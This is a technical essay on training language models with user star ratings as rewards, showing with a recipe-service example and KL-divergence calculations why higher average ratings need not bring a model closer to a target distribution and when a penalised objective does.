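# User Ratings as a Reward Signal: When Higher Scores Mean Answers Closer to a Target Distribution

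## Ratings, rewards and target distributions

Many chatbots, translation services and image generators let users score their output, for example with one to five stars or a thumbs up or down. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a product, and can also use them to train the model to give highly scored answers more often. Such training is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which covers methods that improve a model using people's judgements of its output. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of several stages in building a large model.

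High scores are seldom the only goal. A developer who deploys a model in a domain such as recipes or legal forms usually has at least a rough idea of which answers users should get, and in what proportions. Training on ratings makes sense if higher scores bring the model closer to that target distribution.

### A model as a spread of answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore gives a probability distribution over answers for any prompt, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) defines a language model this way. The same question can get different answers because the service usually draws a new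 one from this distribution each time.

Training on feedback usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model and written π_ref. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase on average. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from π_ref, and the penalty's weight, β, controls how far training can move the model to increase the reward.

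The target distribution, written p*, gives the probabilities with which an ideal model for the domain would produce each possible answer. Usually nobody can write it out in full, but sometimes a developer can state part of it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give the example of a model that should mention women in 50% of its texts. (The phrase has another use in the literature: Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, apply "target distribution" to the choice of which behaviours a person gets to judge.)

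Suppose a recipe service answers the prompt "Suggest a dinner for tonight" with a vegetable dish (A), a fish dish (B) or a meat dish (C). The current model leans toward meat, and the people who run the service would like the proportions reversed.

| Kind of answer | Reference model (π_ref) | Target (p*) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

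The density ratio in the last column is the target probability divided by the reference probability. To match the target, the service should suggest vegetable dishes two and a half times as often as it does now, and meat dishes less than half as often. It would miss the target if it suggested vegetable dishes to everyone, even if each suggestion were good.

### KL divergence

To ask whether training has brought a model closer to p*, one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers it is

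KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers y and ln is the natural logarithm. In words: take the log of how much likelier each answer is under P than under Q, and average those logs using the probabilities in P. The result is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For the recipe service, with the target first,

KL(p* ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 × ln 2.5 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.458 + 0 − 0.183 = 0.275.

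Swapping the two distributions gives 0.275 again only because the target is the reference model with the probabilities of A and C exchanged. In general the order matters, sometimes a great deal. Suppose a model has dropped meat altogether and gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With this model first, the divergence is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 1.33, or about 0.224, which makes it closer to the target than the reference model is. With the target first, the divergence is infinite, because the target gives C a positive probability and the model gives it zero. So the claim that training moved the model closer to the target can be true in one order and false in the other.

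Researchers use the KL divergence with its two distributions in either order. The penalty that keeps a model close to its reference copy puts the trained model first, as in Lambert's formula. The distribution-matching methods that Korbak and colleagues study start from an explicit target distribution and put it first.

### One answer, one score

A rating provides little information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) describe a translation system that receives a sentence, produces one translation and gets back a score for it. The system receives no correct translation and no score for any other translation. For a sentence of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, they count roughly 10^94 possible outputs, and the system tests only one. Their example of a real interface comes from Facebook,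 which showed users a German sentence, its machine translation and a row of five stars.

Researchers call this a bandit setting, after the slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one arm learns what that arm pays and nothing about the others. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) was already aimed at domain adaptation, in which a large general translation system adjusts to a particular domain or user from such scores alone.

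In the recipe example, a user who gives a meat dish two stars tells the developer nothing about vegetable dishes. The developer learns about those only when the model suggests one, which at the start happens one time in five. The score also covers the whole answer, so two stars may mean that the user wanted fish or that the instructions left out the oven temperature.

Ratings from deployed products are also harder to interpret because users choose whether to give them. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer, and suggest that a volunteered thumbs up or thumbs down indicates a very positive or very negative reaction. A log of volunteered ratings may therefore contain little information about the many answers that people found only acceptable.

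### From rating to reward

The most direct way to train on a rating is to use it as the reward. The developer rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so that one star counts as 0, three stars as 0.5 and five stars as 1. The model samples an answer and a user rates it. An update then makes the answer more probable if its rating is above the rating predicted for that prompt, and less probable if it is below. Nguyen and colleagues trained translation models this way, using a second network to make the predictions. They simulated the raters with a program that computed an automatic quality score and then distorted it to resemble human scoring. They also noted that all the earlier work they knew of assumed that the score received is exactly the score the system should maximise, which they called "highly unrealistic" for user feedback.

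Direct training can also use stored ratings. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) fit a model to a log by minimising a squared error. Each entry in the log holds a prompt, an answer and a reward, with a thumbs-up recorded as 1. They use this format because user logs mostly contain single answers with a reaction attached. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) also uses unpaired scores, to train image generators. The ideal rule would make an output more probable when its reward is above a certain threshold and less probable when it is below. That threshold differs from prompt to prompt and is intractable to compute, so the method approximates the rule. It also treats the score as a noisy stand-in for the reward that matters.

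The alternative is to use a reward model, a second model that developers train on the collected judgements until it can predict the score of an answer that no person has seen. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because their simulated robots and Atari players needed far more experience than people could judge. People gave feedback on less than 1% of it, and the reward model scored the rest.

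A reward model can be trained on star ratings as well as on comparisons. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) trained one on only 800 translations, each rated on a five-point scale. Using it to train a translation system raised the system's score on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with human translations, by more than one point. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people sort clips of simulated behaviour into classes such as "bad", "ok" and "very good". Their reward model sets the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many clips as the person put there, which partly adjusts for some people giving top marks more freely than others.

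A reward model uses a small number of ratings to score many more answers. Training then maximises predicted user ratings, and where the predictions are wrong, the model being trained may shift toward answers that the reward model overrates. For this reason, Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives. Using ratings directly removes this prediction error but leaves any existing gap between the ratings and the developer's aim.

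### Ratings and comparisons

In most RLHF, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one instead of giving star ratings. Metz and colleagues observe that pairwise choices have become so common that people often use "RLHF" to mean only learning from preferences. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on these relative judgements and keep any ratings as side information. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, developers mostly discard the strength and record only which answer the rater preferred.

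The standard way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). An answer whose score is 1 higher is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose score is 2 higher about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and comparisons cannot fix an absolute level. White and colleagues note that a rater who compares two poor samples can say which is better but not that both are bad. Ratings let the rater say so. However, Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains.

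Ordinal feedback identifies the better answer, and cardinal feedback also measures how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always pick the best available model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first of three prompts, an improvement worth 100 units. Its rival improves the wording on the other two, and each of those improvements is worth 0.2 units. The rival wins two of the three comparisons, so it ranks higher when only wins are counted.

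Whitfill and Slocum ask raters how much money an improvement would be worth to them, rather than asking for star ratings. They point out that one star out of five is not meaningfully five times less good than five stars. A star rating looks cardinal because it is a number. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 makes it look more cardinal, but assumes that the step from one star to two is as large as the step from four to five.

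### The claim and its two readings

The claim under test is that a higher score means an answer closer to the target distribution. Many studies assume something like this. In *Domain Adaptation based on Human Feedback for Enhancing Generative Model Denoising Abilities* (2023), people label denoised images from an unfamiliar domain "Good" or "Bad", and a reward model trained on those labels is used to adapt the denoising model to that domain. According to Christiano and colleagues, an older project by Wilson and colleagues defined the reward as distance to an unknown target policy (a rule for choosing actions). The claim is then true by definition, and the experiments could not have contradicted it because the "human" feedback was generated from the same mathematical model.

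The claim is ambiguous because KL divergence compares two distributions, and a single answer is not a distribution.

The claim can be read as being about single answers: if users score one answer above another, the target favours the higher-scored answer more. "Favours" can mean that the target gives the answer a higher probability, or that the answer has a higher density ratio. Both measures rank the answers in the recipe example A, B, C, but they need not agree, because an answer can be common under the target and still be one that the current model gives too often. *TabRSI* (2026), a method for generating rows of tabular data, uses a score designed to fit the single-answer reading. A classifier tries to tell generated records from real ones, and a generated record scores higher the harder it is to tell apart. To move the generator to a new domain, the developer swaps in real records from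 that domain.

On the other reading, the claim is that, of two models, the one with the higher average rating has the distribution closer to p*. A model's average rating is the sum of its answers' ratings, each weighted by how often the model gives that answer. For the reference model above, that is 0.2 times the rating of A, plus 0.3 times the rating of B, plus 0.5 times the rating of C. An increase in this average does not by itself mean that the three weights have moved toward 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

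Some targets apply only to a model's outputs as a whole. If the target is for 50% of texts to mention a woman, no single text can meet it, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that a reward computed on one text at a time cannot define such a goal. Image generation has a similar difficulty. A standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large batch of generated images with real ones, and *AdaGen* (2026) notes that a figure computed over 50,000 images is hard to attribute to any particular step the generator took. *AdaGen* instead uses a learned judge that scores each image separately and keeps learning as the generator improves. *TabRSI* also refits its classifier after every update, so that the scores reflect what the generator currently produces.

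A user's star rating includes no such correction. Someone who likes vegetable curry gives it five stars whether the service suggests it to a fifth of its users or to all of them, because that person sees one suggestion and can't tell what other users got.

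## Theory: why a higher average rating need not mean a closer distribution

We have to define the distance between a single answer, such as vegetable curry, and the target distribution. At least three definitions seem reasonable, and they assign different scores to the same answers. With any of them, a model can get a higher average rating without being closer to the target distribution.

### What "close" could mean for one answer

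The simplest option is to call an answer close if the target gives it a high probability. This follows from the KL formula, because a distribution with all its probability on one answer y has a divergence from p* of −ln p*(y). That is 0.69 for the vegetable dish (A), 1.20 for the fish dish (B) and 1.61 for the meat dish (C). Raters who used this definition would give the highest ratings to whatever is most common in the domain.

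Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analysed a similar rule, in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the starting model gives it. As the penalty for departing from the starting model shrinks, the best model under that reward approaches one that always gives the most likely answer. They call this sharpening. According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), recent analyses suggest that the gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks arise in much the same way, with probability concentrating on answers that the base model already favoured.

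Alternatively, an answer is close if it has a high density ratio. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build a reward for image generators. It trains a classifier to tell real images from generated ones, and uses the classifier's odds that an image is real as an estimate of the density ratio. For the recipe service, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of target and reference answers would give a vegetable dish a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 71% chance of coming from the target, which is odds of 2.5 to 1. This definition favours answers that the model gives too rarely, even if the target rarely gives them either. An answer that the target gives once in a hundred times and the model once in ten thousand has a density ratio of 100, far higher than the vegetable dish's 2.5.

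A developer might instead collect examples from the domain and score each answer by its similarity to the nearest one. A recipe would then count the same whether it appeared in the collection once or 500 times, so a model could get the highest possible score by always giving the same recipe. A good new recipe unlike anything in the collection would score badly.

Nobody rating a dinner suggestion computes any of these. Similarity is perhaps the closest to something a person could judge, since it requires only the answer and some memory of what such answers look like. A density ratio depends on what other users get, which the rater can't see. Beltran-Velez and colleagues think that rewards learned from human preferences match the density ratio only incidentally. People like well-formed faces, which real photographs have, but they also like pretty pictures, and that preference moves the generator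 away from the distribution of real photographs.

### Why averages cannot rank models by distance

Suppose, generously, that the raters are perfect and apply whichever definition the developer likes. Each answer y then has a fixed rating r(y), and a model π has the average rating

R(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y).

The average rating is linear in the model's probabilities, so if half the users get one model and half get another, the average for the whole service is midway between the two models' averages. Distance from the target is not linear. Suppose one model always suggests A, and another suggests B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. Each model's KL divergence from the target, KL(π ‖ p*), is ln 2, or about 0.693. If half the users get each model, the service as a whole gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which matches the target exactly, so its divergence is 0.

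If the target gives more than one answer, no ratings can ensure both that a higher average always means a closer model and that equal averages mean equal distances. Consider a model that always gives the same top-rated answer. Its average equals the top rating, so the target's average is either lower or the same. If it is lower, the one-answer model has a higher average than the target but is farther from the target, which is at distance zero from itself. If it is the same, the two have equal averages but different distances.

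This argument holds however people arrived at the ratings, and for any measure of distance that is zero only at the target. With three answers, one can draw it as a triangle in which every model is a point. Models with the same average rating lie on a straight line, parallel to the lines for other averages. Models at the same distance from the target lie on a curve around it, cut off where it meets the triangle's edges. Moving steadily toward higher averages eventually leads to an edge or a corner.

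Expanding the KL formula shows what the average leaves out:

KL(π ‖ p*) = Σ π(y) × [−ln p*(y)] − H(π).

Here H(π) is the entropy of the model, which measures how spread out its answers are and is zero for a model that always gives the same one. The sum is an average of fixed scores, one per answer, which raters could in principle supply. They could not supply the entropy, because it depends on all the model's probabilities at once. For the target, both terms are 1.03, so the distance is zero. For the model that always suggests A, the sum is 0.69, so it looks better than the target on that term alone. But its entropy is zero, so subtracting it leaves a distance of 0.69.

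Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, make the same point for agents that act over many steps. For any fixed reward, some policy with no randomness is optimal. For certain other goals, such as maximizing entropy, no such policy is optimal. They therefore let the reward change during training. In one version, the reward at each round depends on the average of all the policies so far. When the goal is a small KL divergence from a target, this reward is, up to a constant, the log of the ratio of an answer's target frequency to its frequency so far. For the recipe service, it would start at +0.92 for vegetable dishes and −0.92 for meat, then shrink toward zero as the proportions approached the target. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar, practical method for language models. A classifier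 learns to tell a teacher model's answers from a student's, its score serves as the student's reward, and the classifier and student train in alternation.

Real ratings may not be fixed either. Someone who gets vegetable curry every evening will presumably start rating it lower. This would act as a crude version of a changing reward, but only for regular users who see the repetition.

### Rising ratings, growing distance

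In this example, users give the vegetable dish (A) five stars, the fish dish (B) three and the meat dish (C) one, which rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0. These ratings rank the answers correctly by both target probability and density ratio, so the raters have made no mistake. Each round of training multiplies the probability of A by 6.25 and that of B by 2.5, leaves C unchanged, and then rescales all three to add up to 1. The factors are chosen so that the first round produces the target distribution.

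| Model | A | B | C | Average rating | KL from model to target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| After round 1 (the target) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.65 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 0.767 | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.859 | 0.169 |
| After round 3 | 0.904 | 0.087 | 0.009 | 0.947 | 0.399 |
| One run with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.64 |
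| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. The average rating rises steadily down the table, while the distance falls to zero and then climbs. By the third round, the service is further from its target than it was before training. The run with the weak penalty ends with an almost perfect average of 0.995 but is more than twice as far from the target as the reference model. With the target first in the formula, the difference is larger still, at 2.18 nats against the reference model's 0.275.

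Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, find this kind of overshoot in a published method called REBEL. In each round, REBEL penalises departures from the previous round's model rather than from the original one. The tilt toward high rewards therefore compounds, and after enough rounds the model puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward answer, which maximises expected reward but misses the target distribution.

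A service can also average 0.65 without matching the target distribution. For example, one that suggested vegetable dishes 65% of the time, meat 35% of the time and fish never would have that average, but it would be 0.366 nats from the target, further than the untrained reference model.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are simpler but have the same problem. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers rewards that are either 0 or 1. Every model that gives only approved answers then has an average reward of 1, whether it spreads its probability over all of them or always gives the same one, so the reward doesn't favor either. Dymetman's toy example has five possible answers, three of them valid, and a target that gives the valid ones with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate model gives valid answers 93% of the time, in the right proportions. Another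 gives them 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second has the higher average reward but is further from the target. Matching the target would require moving 54% of its probability to other answers, compared with 7% for the first.

### How collapse happens

Training has collapsed when it ends with nearly all probability on one or a few top-rated answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences perfectly, maximising the average reward still puts all probability on the best answer.

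Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the process as it unfolds. They take a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer and let training climb the average rating in infinitely small steps. Call an answer's rating minus the model's current average its advantage. Then the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, i and j, changes at the rate

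p_i × (advantage of i) − p_j × (advantage of j).

In the reference model, A has an advantage of 0.65 and B has one of 0.15, so A gains on B at a rate of 0.2 × 0.65 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.085. At the target, where training should ideally stop, the rate is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.22. The push away from fish is more than twice as strong at the target as at the start, because A is common there and the model gets rewarded for it more often.

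Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, even among equally rewarded answers. That claim is too strong when every answer has exactly the same rating, because all the advantages are then zero and their own equation predicts no change. If only the top answers tie, the more common one gains probability relative to the rarer one for as long as the model still gives some worse answers.

They propose dividing each reward by how often the model gives the answer. A model with probabilities proportional to the ratings is then a stable end point. For the recipe service, that model would give two thirds vegetable dishes, one third fish and no meat, which is 0.227 nats from the target and slightly closer than the reference model. Reaching the target would require ratings proportional to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but people do not rate dishes in proportion to how often each should appear.

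The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which helps only if it is strong enough. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed increase in reward multiplies an answer's odds by a fixed factor, which becomes very large when the penalty is weak. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a half-point advantage in rating multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 148. The paper argues that the collapsed model is the correct solution to the problem the developer set.

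Collapse can also add little to the measured distance, because KL from model to target, as Lambert explains, penalises a model only where it places probability. A model that drops some of the target's answers and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL of −ln(share of the target's probability kept). If the target is a thousand equally likely recipes, a model that produces only half of them is just 0.69 nats away, and one that produces a single recipe is 6.9 nats away.

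That leniency does not by itself cause collapse. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a target that mixes two bell curves in fixed proportions, one for an old behaviour and one for a new one. Training that minimises KL from model to target recovers the right mixture. But one reward-driven method they analyse can put all the probability on the better-rewarded behaviour when the pull toward the original model is too weak.

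### When collapse does harm

The proof above doesn't apply when the target has only one answer, because a model that always gives that answer matches the target. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts into eight kinds by how much variety a user would want. A user who asks "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" wants no variety. If users give the top rating only to the right answer, and always give it, training can maximize the average rating without harm. Sharpening can even help here. Huang and colleagues had language models draw 50 answers to a question and keep the one that the model itself considered likeliest. On many combinations of model and task, this beat the usual shortcut of choosing the likeliest token at each step.

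Variety can be useful even in tasks with a correct answer. A model asked how many divisors 196 has should always reach the same number, but Jain and colleagues count different ways of getting there as useful variety. Losing that variety can also reduce accuracy. Dymetman cites growing evidence that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards do better on a single attempt but worse when they get many, sometimes worse than the model before training. For translation and summaries, Korbak, Perez and Buckley grant that one could reasonably care only about the single best output. They still see reasons to keep the whole distribution, including that it lets a developer measure how uncertain the model is.

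For other prompts, variety matters. One of the prompts in Jain and colleagues' scheme asks the model to roll a make-believe six-sided die. A model that always rolls a four gives a valid answer every time, and a user who asks once has no reason to complain, but the model's distribution is ln 6, or 1.79 nats, from that of a fair die. A model can likewise give good but repetitive answers when asked for riddles, stories or ideas for Mother's Day. When Jain and colleagues asked several chatbots for a metaphor involving time, the answers repeatedly involved rivers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of variety in model output, treats convergence as the main way to fail at creative tasks. It reports that as a collection of essays grows, each further essay adds less that is new, and that this decline is steeper for essays by models than for essays by people.

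## Theory: the condition under which ratings lead a model to the target

The KL penalty adds the model's entropy, which the average rating leaves out. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which is about models that check reasoning steps, expands the penalty using the same method applied above to the distance from the target.

With the entropy restored, a single number can rank models by their distance from the distribution determined by the ratings, the reference model and β.

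### From a penalised average to a distribution

Take one prompt. Training looks for the model π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β × ln (π(y) / π_ref(y))].

The rating r(y) equals β × ln exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))].

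This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise. Maximising the average rating minus the penalty is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence to π_β. Researchers call π_β an exponential tilt of the reference model.

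Dymetman traces the objective to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007. Korbak, Perez and Buckley used the identity in 2022 to argue that people had misunderstood RLHF. They treat it as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior belief, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π_β is the updated belief. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty makes a model collapse, while methods that minimise a divergence without maximising any reward work well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution.

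One can also reach π_β by calculus, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero. The identity is more useful here because it also covers models that have not reached the optimum. For the recipe service, with ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a penalty strength of β = 0.546, it gives these figures:

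| Model | Average rating | Penalty | Average minus penalty | KL from model to target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| Target | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model after round 2 | 0.859 | 0.451 | 0.408 | 0.169 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.878 | 0.122 | 0.693 |

The target ranks third out of four by average rating. Subtracting the penalty puts the models in order of their distance from the target, and each distance can be calculated from the result. For example, the reference model is 0.15 below the best possible value, and dividing that by 0.546 gives its distance, 0.275. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore recommends comparing training methods by the penalised average.

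A neural network may be unable to represent π_β exactly. Dymetman shows that the identity still holds then, so the target of training is the available model with the smallest KL divergence to π_β. That model may leave out some of the answers, because KL in this order penalizes omissions only lightly. Dymetman expects this problem to get worse as β shrinks.

### The log-ratio condition

The identity holds for any ratings, including random ones, so it does not show that training leads to p*. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning from preferences, similarly criticizes proofs that RLHF converges to the best solution of its own objective. It calls them "a tautology" because they do not explain why that solution is desirable.

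For training to aim at p*, the tilted distribution π_β has to equal p*. Setting the two equal and solving for the rating gives

r(y) = β × ln [p*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β × ln Z.

An answer's rating must therefore equal β times the log of its density ratio, plus a number that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This number can take any value, because it multiplies every term by the same factor, which dividing by Z cancels. The condition is necessary and sufficient wherever the reference model gives an answer a positive probability.

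The added number can differ between prompts because the overall objective is an average of separate problems, one for each prompt, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* explains. If users gave every dessert recipe an extra tenth of a point, the best model would stay the same. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this property to train image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. They cannot compute Z, so they generate several images for a prompt and subtract the group's average score from each image's score, which cancels the unknown constant.

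For a target that mixes an old and a new behaviour, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give the required reward as β times the log of the ratio of the target density to the reference density. With this reward, Z is exactly 1 and the best model is exactly the target mixture. They call the reward a log-density correction because it is positive for outputs that the reference model gives less often than the target does, and negative for those it gives more often.

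The recipe service's ratings happen to satisfy the condition. The logs of the density ratios 2.5, 1 and 0.4 are 0.916, 0 and −0.916. Multiplying these by 0.546 and adding 0.5 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which correspond to ratings of five stars, three stars and one star. The tilt multiplies the reference probabilities by 6.25, 2.5 and 1, the same factors that produced the target in the first round of the earlier example.

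When the target is another model, researchers can compute the log ratio directly. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to the same text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning beyond Teacher* that this amounts to penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1, where the reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference probability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the formula in reverse, using the log ratio between a model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning to recover the reward behind the change, up to a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

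### Targets that users define by approving answers

Thumbs-up data can supply the density ratio between the target and the reference model if the developer lets users' approval define the target. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) treats the reference model's answers as a mixture in which a share α comes from a distribution of preferred answers, which is the target, and the rest from a distribution of non-preferred answers. By Bayes' rule, an answer's density ratio is then the fraction of users who approve of it, divided by α.

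Suppose that all users approve of the vegetable dish, 40% approve of the fish dish and 16% approve of the meat dish. The reference model then has an overall approval rate of 40%. Dividing each dish's approval rate by this overall rate gives density ratios of 2.5, 1 and 0.4. A developer could reach the target by keeping only the suggestions that got a thumbs-up and training the model to imitate them.

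Reinforcement learning would need the log of the approval rate as its reward, with β = 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley give a similar example: if the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the best model is the original one conditioned on the text being inoffensive. But a developer who counts each thumbs-up as 1 and each thumbs-down as 0 is maximising the approval rate itself, not its log. For the recipe service with β = 0.546, this gives proportions of about 0.49, 0.25 and 0.26, so meat becomes slightly more common than fish.

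The approach also assumes that the developer wants the proportions found among approved suggestions. If the reference model suggested meat much more often, meat would make up a larger share of the approved suggestions, even if users' tastes stayed the same.

### Right order, wrong spacing

A rating scale can rank the answers correctly and still lead to the wrong proportions. Suppose users like fish almost as much as vegetables and rate A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0. With β = 0.546, the tilt multiplies the reference probabilities by 6.25, 5.2 and 1. The best model then gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.38, 0.47 and 0.15, so fish is now the most common suggestion, although users rate vegetable dishes higher.

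That model is 0.065 nats from the target, compared with 0.275 for the reference model, so the ratings have helped, but they have also put the wrong dish first. No other value of β would lead exactly to the target, because changing β scales all the gaps between ratings by the same factor. Here the gap between fish and meat is nine times the gap between vegetables and fish, and the target requires them to be equal.

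The effect of a rating error depends on its size divided by β. If an answer gets one star too many, its odds relative to the other answers are 1.6 times too high at β = 0.546 and 12 times too high at β = 0.1. Ratings therefore need to be much more accurate when the penalty is weak (small β).

Equal ratings also affect the result, perhaps more than users intend, because two answers with the same rating keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If users approve of vegetables and fish and disapprove of meat, then as β shrinks the tilted distribution approaches 40% vegetables and 60% fish, which are the reference model's proportions with meat removed. Dymetman proves this result in general for binary rewards. A developer who wanted more vegetables than fish would need users to rate vegetables higher.

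### The same ratings from a different starting model

The right ratings also depend on the reference model. Suppose the recipe service starts from one that assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The target is still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and users still rate more typical dishes higher, giving A, B and C ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| | A | B | C | KL to target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
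| New reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| Best model with ratings 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Target | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

Training with the same β of 0.546 makes the distance four times as large. Vegetable dishes get the highest ratings, and the target does give them most often. But the new reference model already gives them too often, and training makes it give them even more often.

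The density ratios are now 0.71, 1.5 and 2. To satisfy the log-ratio condition on a scale from 0 to 1, users would have to rate the vegetable dish 0, the fish dish 0.72 and the meat dish 1, with β at about 0.97. Half of all ideal suggestions would then get the lowest possible score. Users are unlikely to rate a good vegetable curry 0 just because other people are getting too many vegetable dishes.

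The wording of the rating question therefore matters. Raters asked "How good is this answer?" or "Is this the sort of answer we should give?" will tend to rate typical answers highly. To meet the condition, they need to answer "Should we give this more often than we do now?", which requires knowing how often the model already gives such answers. Quality ratings can be a substitute when the model's main fault is giving too many bad answers, because good answers are then under-represented. They stop being a good substitute once the remaining fault is the proportions in which the model gives different good answers.

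### What a bounded score cannot do

Ratings have a minimum and a maximum, so they can't represent every possible log density ratio. On a scale from 0 to 1, two ratings differ by at most 1, so training can change the relative odds of two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This limit is 6.25 at β = 0.546 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The recipe service example requires a factor of exactly 6.25, so its ratings use the whole scale.

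Suppose instead that one in ten of a model's recipes contains a dangerous instruction, and the target allows one in a million. The odds of a safe recipe against a dangerous one have to rise by a factor of about 111,000, so β can be no larger than 0.086. With β at 0.086, each extra star on a five-star scale multiplies an answer's odds by 18. A safe five-star recipe would therefore become much more likely relative to a safe four-star one, even if the target gave both equally often. A coarse scale thus makes it hard to use the same β to suppress dangerous answers and preserve the balance among harmless ones.

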